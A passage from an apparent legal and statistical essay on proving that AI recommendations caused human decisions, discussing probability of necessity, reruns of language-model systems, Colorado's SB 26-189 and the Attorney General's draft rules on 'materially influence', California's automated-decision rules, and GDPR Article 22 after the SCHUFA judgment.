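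An early judgment can mislead for other reasons too. A clerk who knows that the system will check her work may type the first thing that comes to mind. A clerk who has written down her decision may resist a score that would have swayed her if she had seen it first. After a year with the system, earlier scores may have influenced even her first impression. A recorded "deny" is good evidence for the insurer, but it doesn't show whether a surprisingly low score would have made her look again.

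Logs also record how long a reviewer spent on a file. If the clerk signed four seconds after opening it, she didn't read it. Longer times are much less informative. Caseworkers in the food-stamp trial took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 seconds without, although the suggestions changed many of their answers. In the Kenyan trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

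Override rates are also easy to misread. In the bail trial, the judge departed from the tool's recommendation in 24% of cases after seeing it. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30% of cases, so most of the 76% agreement would have happened anyway. An insurer that wants to interpret its override rate should hide the output on some files and count how often its clerks' decisions differ from it.

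The rate should also come from outputs like the disputed one. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the Kenyan clinics. Reviewers found 115 harmful recommendations, and 67 of them appeared in the final notes, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits overall. A patient with one of those 67 would still want to see the first draft, in case the clinician had already made the same mistake.

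### Rerunning the system

When the complaint is about wrong data, somebody can correct the data and run the system again. If the woman's corrected score is still 60 or above, the wrong wages probably made no difference. If it is 35, the question becomes whether the clerk would have followed a recommendation to pay.

A rerun needs the version of the system that was in use on the day of the decision, with the same settings and the same data apart from the wages. A newer version might give 35 because the developer has improved it, so its result wouldn't show whether the wages made the difference.

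A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single rerun is only one sample. Suppose the insurer's system is a language model, and an expert runs it 100 times with the correct wages. It recommends payment 80 times. Based on other evidence, there is a 90% chance that the clerk would have followed a recommendation to pay. If the clerk would have denied the claim whenever the system recommended denial, the chance that the wrong wages cost the woman her money is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

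Proving separately that each of the two steps was more likely than not is not enough. With a 70% chance at each step, the chance of both is only 49%, so she loses.

A rerun is most useful when the reviewer copies every output, because a different output would then almost certainly have led to a different decision. An insurer might therefore use evidence of careful review both to answer the charge of rubber-stamping and to make it harder to prove that a corrected output would have changed the decision.

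### Deciding one case from group statistics

Many lawyers dislike deciding a case from statistics about other cases. Suppose an experiment shows that clerks deny 60% of claims with the recommendation and 20% without it. If courts accepted those rates as sufficient proof, every claimant denied after an adverse recommendation would win on causation, including up to a third whom the clerks would have denied anyway. If the rates were 60% and 40%, and the recommendation never turned a denial into an approval, every claimant would lose, though a third of them would have been paid without the recommendation. Neither result would depend on the facts of a particular claim, including whether the recommendation changed the clerk's decision.

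An English court showed some of this reluctance in the care-home Covid ruling, where evidence of risk did not prove contribution.

In an example from Tian and Pearl, the plaintiff objects to evidence from a randomised trial. Mr. A took a drug and died. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. On those figures alone, PN is at least 2/16, or 12.5%, and the manufacturer argues that the drug makes little difference. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A, unlike the people in the trial, chose to take the drug, and produces records of patients who made their own choice. Among them, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died.

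Together, the records and the trial prove the plaintiff right, although the records alone seem to favour the manufacturer even more. Among 2,000 patients, half of whom choose the drug, the trial implies that 28 would die if nobody took it. In ordinary use, 28 non-users and 2 users die. Those 28 non-users are everyone who would have died without the drug, so the 2 users would otherwise have lived, and PN is 1.

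Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, and real data would rarely be so neat. But the example applies wherever reviewers choose when to consult an AI system. Clerks may ask a chatbot mainly about files they are unsure of, where its answer is most likely to change the decision. A trial that put the chatbot's answer on every file would then understate the chatbot's effect on the files clerks actually ask about.

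The best reply to the objection is to use statistics about files more like the claimant's. Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that measuring further facts about the cases can narrow the bounds on PN. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does something similar using partial knowledge of what affects what.

Suppose half the files in the insurer's 60% and 40% trial contain some other ground for denial, such as a missing form.

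| Files | Denied with the recommendation | Denied without it | PN is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ground for denial | 80% | 76% | 5% |
| No other ground | 40% | 4% | 90% |
| All | 60% | 40% | 33% |

A claimant whose file had no other problem can now prove her case easily, while one with a missing form probably cannot. The result depends on what was in the file, as the objector wanted.

The food-stamp trial is a real example of this pattern. The figures below are for caseworkers' wrong answers, and PN is calculated for those that followed a wrong suggestion.

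| Questions | Wrong with no suggestion | Wrong after a wrong suggestion | PN is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 70% | 64% |
| Medium | 46% | 78% | 41% |
| Hard | 78% | 87% | 11% |

A client who received bad advice on an easy question could argue that the chatbot was probably to blame, while a client with a hard question might well have received bad advice anyway. But the easy group contained only four questions. Dividing cases into smaller groups makes the cases in each group more similar but leaves fewer to count, and each side's lawyers will look for the grouping that helps their client. It would be safer for the expert to choose the groups before seeing the results.

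Individual evidence also relies on generalisations, contrary to what the objection assumes. A court that believes a note the clerk made at 10.00 relies on the general fact that clerks usually write down what they think. A court that infers from her past decisions that she would have paid is using statistics about a single clerk. Individual evidence differs from a trial's results in that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different, since a clerk who meant to deny the claim would not usually have typed "pay". That is a good reason to prefer her note to a trial when both are available.

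When there is no note, refusing to look at the trial doesn't produce a more individual decision. The claimant simply loses because she has the burden of proof. That seems especially unfair if the insurer could have recorded its clerks' first judgments cheaply and chose not to. A court could reasonably give more weight to the group figures in that situation, provided they come from similar files and similar reviewers. (Some statutes go further and presume a causal link.)

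## How statutes decide when an AI output counts

Under draft rules from Colorado's Attorney General, the state would presume a causal link of this kind. Suppose a leasing agent in Denver reads an AI system's recommendation to reject a tenant's application and then rejects the application. The state would presume that the recommendation influenced the decision unless the landlord produced evidence that it did not.

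Losing that argument would not automatically mean the landlord owed the tenant money. Colorado uses the test to decide which companies must tell people about their AI systems, help them correct wrong data and offer them a human review. California and the European Union have laws with similar aims but different tests. A legislature can reasonably accept a looser causal test for requiring a company to notify someone than a court would for awarding damages.

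### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first act on AI decisions, passed in 2024, covered systems that made a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a loan or a home, or were a "substantial factor" in making one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This test is weaker than the tort test of the same name because the output didn't have to change the outcome. Even a recommendation that a leasing agent considered and rejected might have qualified, since it could have changed her mind.

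The 2024 act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the mandatory risk-management programs and the impact assessments. It covers systems that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal behind the new act, calls this a higher bar than "substantial factor".

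Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it meets two conditions:

- It is a "non-de minimis factor" that somebody uses in making the decision. (A de minimis factor is one too small to matter.)
- It affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision.

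Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Neither does a score that the agent never opened, unless it determined which applications she saw.

It is less clear whether an output can affect the outcome without being a but-for cause of it. If the agent would have rejected the tenant anyway, it seems natural to say that the recommendation did not affect the outcome. Requiring but-for dependence would also keep the second condition from being nearly redundant, because if recommending were always enough, nearly every recommendation that met the first condition would also meet the second.

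The rest of the act does not fit that but-for reading well. It lists recommending and ranking as ways to affect an outcome, even though a recommendation can change how the agent decides without changing what she decides. It also requires landlords to notify tenants before using the system, when nobody yet knows which decisions the system will change. A landlord therefore could not use a but-for test to work out whom to notify.

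The better reading is probably that an output affects the outcome if the reviewer gives it real weight, even if she had another sufficient reason. The NESS test leads to the same result when both reasons influenced her decision. No court has yet had to apply the definition, and the legislature let the Attorney General clarify it with presumptions and examples.

The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. Suppose an AI system's summary of the tenant's rental history mentions an eviction case against her but omits that a court dismissed it. The agent rejects her because he thinks she was evicted. The summary is a but-for cause of the rejection, yet the act may not cover the tool. It would be easier to argue that the act covers the tool if the summary had called her "a risky tenant", because that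 is an inference about her.

### The Attorney General's draft rules

The Attorney General's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. The main draft did not define when an output materially influences a decision. Instead, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor, called Standard 1 and Standard 2. Judging by their content, Standard 1 is a trivial-impact standard and Standard 2 is a substantial-factor standard.

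| | Trivial-impact standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | it had only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome | it was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | That alone does not make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if they played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that helps the company | The reviewer recorded her own judgment first, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off | The reviewer independently examined substantial other information that fitted the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

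One of the two proposals brought back "substantial factor", the phrase the legislature had just removed from the act. In this proposal the phrase helps the company, because the act does not cover an output that is not a substantial factor.

Both standards share a presumption. It arises if the output limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces something like a score, ranking or recommendation, and three more things are true:

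1. The output is about the person whom the decision concerns.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, or somebody used it to screen the information she received.
3. It is consistent with the outcome.

The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the output was de minimis. Under the trivial-impact standard, it can also show that nobody consulted or considered the output. (Evidence that the agent decided against the recommendation hardly needs to be on the list, because the presumption would not have arisen.)

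The six cases come out as follows for a system that recommends rejecting the tenant.

| Case | Does the presumption arise? | Result under the trivial-impact standard | Result under the substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive: the agent is in doubt and the recommendation settles it | Yes | Influence | Unclear if she also studied the application |
| Confirming: she finds her own grounds to reject | Yes | Influence, unless she recorded her view first or has similar evidence | Probably no influence |
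| Overridden: she accepts the tenant anyway | No | Probably no influence | Probably no influence |
| Rubber-stamped: she copies every recommendation | Yes | Influence | Influence |
| Redundant: two systems recommend rejection and either is enough | Yes, for each | Influence by both | Probably influence by both |
| Screened-out: software removes the application before she sees it | Yes | Influence | Influence |

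The substantial-factor standard has a serious weakness in the decisive case. Suppose the agent spends half an hour on the tenant's income, references and rental history, finds the application evenly balanced, and then follows the recommendation to reject it. The landlord can show that she examined much other information, understood it and had the authority to decide. An evenly balanced file is also consistent with rejection. The landlord may therefore be able to rebut the presumption even though the output was a but-for cause of the rejection.

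The same thing could happen to Amir, who missed a promotion because an AI system, whose score made up a tenth of the marks, gave him six points too few. His interview, work sample and references counted for much more, so his employer could call the AI score de minimis. The Attorney General could prevent this by adding that an output is never de minimis if a correct one would have changed the result.

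If ten systems all recommend rejection, the landlord could also call each one a small factor compared with the other nine. Treating all ten as one input would avoid this problem, at least where the landlord chose to use them together.

The presumption also depends on what "consistent with the outcome" means. Suppose the agent would have charged a security deposit of $1,500 but charges $1,900 after the system recommends $2,500. The recommendation raised the deposit by $400, but the landlord could argue that $1,900 is inconsistent with $2,500. And if a glowing recommendation makes the agent suspicious and leads her to reject the tenant, no presumption arises, even though the output caused the rejection. The state could still prove influence in these cases, but it would have to find the evidence itself.

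### Arguments over the October redraft

The Attorney General's office had promised any redraft by 23 September, but the revised draft is dated 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the revision adopts the substantial-factor standard and keeps the presumption. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence of consistently applied cut-offs, an independent review of substantial information, or other records from the time of the decision. The Attorney General must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

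Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomes the choice of standard but wants the presumption narrowed, mainly because it "conflates correlation with causation". It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate system, so the more accurate the system, the more often companies will have to rebut the presumption.

He is right that a match is weak evidence of influence, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed. But a presumption only settles who must produce evidence, and the landlord has the agent's notes and the log and can question the agent, while the tenant has only a rejection letter. If the landlord cannot show how its own agent reached her decision, having to explain the system's role to the tenant is a small burden.

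Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review outputs. This seems wrong, because independent review is one way to rebut the presumption.

He also asks to exclude tools that only apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an income threshold. Judge Lin's comparison with a spreadsheet in the *Workday* case supports treating the makers of such tools leniently, but it is a poor reason to exclude the tools from the act altogether. A program that correctly applies a landlord's income rule to another person's wages can reject a tenant who qualifies, and she needs to know that it did.

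Other industry groups object to the breadth of the act itself. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in July that "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's. It wants a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. Authority is a weak safeguard by itself, because a person who rubber-stamps the output may have full authority and never use it. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, expected companies to find it easier to avoid the act under the substantial-factor standard, given how they use such systems today.

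Business groups at the public hearing on 26 October also complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw says the Attorney General's office has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wants a binding delay. The privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

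xAI added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by suing to challenge Colorado's 2024 act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended. The legislature has since replaced the act, so xAI would have to challenge the new text to stop the new duties.

### What a company owes the person

If a covered system materially influences an adverse decision, the company must write to the person within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role, and explain how to ask for more information, correct personal data and request a human review. The August text of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would also require the company to give the principal reasons for the decision. In one of its examples, an employer tells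 a job applicant that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

A letter like that could help an applicant who later sues, because it shows how much weight the score had. It doesn't show that the score changed the result, since a score given the same weight might be decisive for one candidate and make no difference for another, as with Amir and Beth.

The right to correct data may produce better evidence. Under the August draft, a company that reconsiders a decision after correcting someone's data must repeat the decision process with the correct data and send the person the result. This is the but-for test with a correct output as the comparison case. If a landlord's system rejected the tenant because it had another worker's wages, and the landlord accepts her after the correction, she has good evidence that the error caused the rejection, though it is not conclusive,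 since a different reviewer may make the second decision. The act also requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include the version numbers that an expert would need to rerun the original system.

The right to correction doesn't cover scores, predictions or opinions. A tenant can require the landlord to correct a wrong wage figure, but if the system calculated a score of 78 from accurate data, she can't require the landlord to change it, and her remedy is human review.

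### Meaningful human review

SB 26-189 defines meaningful human review by what the reviewer can do and what she does. She must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the review
- not "default to the system output"
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors

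Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with the power to override the output. The statute also requires the reviewer to look at the evidence and not default to the output, the two requirements that a company that rubber-stamps outputs would find hardest to meet.

The August draft would require the company to record who reviewed the decision, when, what evidence was available and why the reviewer upheld or changed it. Those records would make a false claim of review harder to defend. The draft does not require a more direct test, which is to plant wrong recommendations among the reviewer's cases and see whether the reviewer catches them.

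The act requires meaningful review only after an adverse decision, and then only if the person asks for it and "to the extent commercially reasonable". A landlord can therefore let an agent approve every recommendation without examining it, as long as the landlord gives the required notices and properly reviews the cases of tenants who ask.

The August draft would make the review more independent. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The draft would also bar AI systems from assisting with the review and managers from steering its result. But the reviewer would still see the original output, because the act requires her to understand it. That output could anchor her judgment unless she recorded her own view first.

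Two other parts of the draft are questionable. It treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful, though a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision. In its store credit card example, the reviewer confirms that the system worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the store's threshold, but need not examine the underlying evidence. That may be enough if the threshold is the only criterion and the score is right, but it would miss a score based on somebody else's debts unless the applicant noticed the mistake and asked for a correction.

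### Liability by relative fault

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act gives the tenant no new right to sue, and a company that follows it can still be liable under other laws.

Under the act, material influence matters in one type of private claim. Developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws for a decision that a covered system materially influenced. The developer is liable only if the output materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for.

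These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the developer's liability. The tenant must also prove unlawful discrimination, and a low score is not discrimination merely because it influenced the agent. But the choice between the two draft standards could affect who pays. Under the substantial-factor standard, a developer whose biased score tipped an evenly balanced application might argue that the score was de minimis. The tenant could still bring any other claims she has under Colorado law, because the act preserves them.

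A court must divide fault for the violation between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a developer's system gives lower scores to Hispanic tenants, a landlord using it ignores two warnings about the problem, and a rejected tenant loses $20,000. If the court puts 70% of the fault on the landlord and 30% on the developer, the landlord owes $14,000 and the developer owes $6,000.

If the developer is bankrupt, the tenant could collect the whole $20,000 from the landlord under joint and several liability. The act doesn't create that kind of liability, though it leaves any existing rules in place. Without such a rule, she gets $14,000 and bears the rest of the loss herself.

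The act gives no formula for relative fault, so a court can make the more careless company pay more. The legislature also made contracts void to the extent that they shift a company's liability for its own part in such discrimination onto the other company. A developer with more bargaining power therefore can't avoid its 30% share by making every landlord promise to pay it, though either company can buy insurance.

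CoreLogic was not liable under federal housing law because the property manager's own choices came between CoreLogic's report and the denial. A Colorado court could still find that a landlord's independent decision protects a developer from liability. But the Colorado act expressly allows both to be held liable, so it would be hard to argue that a human decision-maker always protects the developer.

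### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from the same day as Colorado's, 1 January 2027. They apply only when a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, three things must be true:

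1. The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
2. The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The person has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules still apply to the rubber-stamping agent's landlord, because a signature alone is not enough to avoid them. But once an agent meets all three requirements, the rules don't apply, however much the output influenced her. She could study the file, find it evenly balanced and let a wrong score decide against a tenant who would otherwise have got the apartment.

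California's test measures the quality of the human's part in the decision, while Colorado's measures the size of the system's part. The tests often give the same result, because a reviewer who does little leaves more of the decision to the system. They give different results when a wrong output persuades a careful reviewer, because the person reviewed it well but the output still played a large part in the decision.

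California's approach lets a business arrange its review process in advance and know whether the rules apply, without working out what influenced each reviewer. It also gives businesses a strong reason to provide reviewers with training, authority and enough time. Businesses covered by the rules have heavier duties than in Colorado. With some exceptions, they must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, and they must explain how they used the output.

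The substantial-factor standard would bring Colorado closer to California, because both states would then consider whether the reviewer had the knowledge, information and authority to decide for herself. The remaining difference is that Colorado's Attorney General would also consider whether the output played a significantly smaller role than the other information.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

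Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must have safeguards, usually including the chance to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

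The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold these scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision.

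The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say that it made no decision and the lender often could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The court treated the decision as made when SCHUFA produced the score, rather than asking whether the lender's later choice broke the chain of causation. The lender's signature therefore could not make the process human. This is an unusual way to deal with a person who comes between an output and its effect.

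"Draws strongly" appears to require more influence than Colorado's trivial-impact standard, but the court did not set a threshold. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. That is good evidence that lenders relied on the score only if they looked at little else, since people with poor scores often have other problems that could lead to a refusal.

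It is also unclear whether a lender draws strongly on a score when it usually gives the score little weight but lets it settle a close case. A judge would probably find that it does not if he or she looked at the lender's general practice, but might find that it does if he or she looked at the one close case.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract. The court held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be one suitable way to explain this. An applicant could learn, for example, that the score would have passed if the company had not recorded a missed payment. If the missed payment was somebody else's, the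 applicant has much of what they need to argue that the error was a but-for cause of the result.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. This would allow more automated decisions, but it would keep the word "solely" and leave open how much influence a score has.

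The UK has moved closer to California's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A British lender could not rely on an employee's signature as proof of meaningful involvement if the employee copies every score, but it probably could if the employee properly considers each file, even when the score changes the outcome.

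### Decisions that fall outside these laws

The table shows how California's rules and Article 22 would probably apply to the six cases, assuming both cover the company and the type of decision.

| Case | California | Article 22 after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Not covered if the reviewer properly analysed the file | Depends on how strongly the company draws on the score |
| Confirming | Not covered if the reviewer properly analysed the file | Probably not covered |
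| Overridden | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Rubber-stamped | Covered | Covered |
| Redundant | Covered if the reviewer only applies the "either objection" rule | Probably covered on the same condition |
| Screened-out | Covered | Covered |

Colorado, California and the EU all cover decisions in which people do almost nothing. They differ most over decisions where the AI output plainly changed the result but a person also did some real work. Only Colorado's trivial-impact standard clearly covers these, and the October redraft uses the other standard.

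Many decisions fall outside the laws for reasons unrelated to causation. The woman whose wage records were wrong would have no rights under California's automated-decision rules, because the rules do not cover insurance or public benefits. California also exempts businesses below certain size and data thresholds, while Colorado has no such exemption.

Colorado's new act covers decisions about insurance claims and public benefits. But insurers subject to the state's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying with the act in their insurance business, so her insurer would probably have no extra duties to her under it. Most of the act's duties also do not apply to health insurers and Colorado health-care providers covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. A patient in a dispute like the one over UnitedHealth's nH Predict would therefore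 have to rely mainly on other laws. Colorado also exempts some technologies used for fraud prevention, so an agency with a system like Michigan's might argue that the act does not cover its fraud findings, even when nobody reviewed them.
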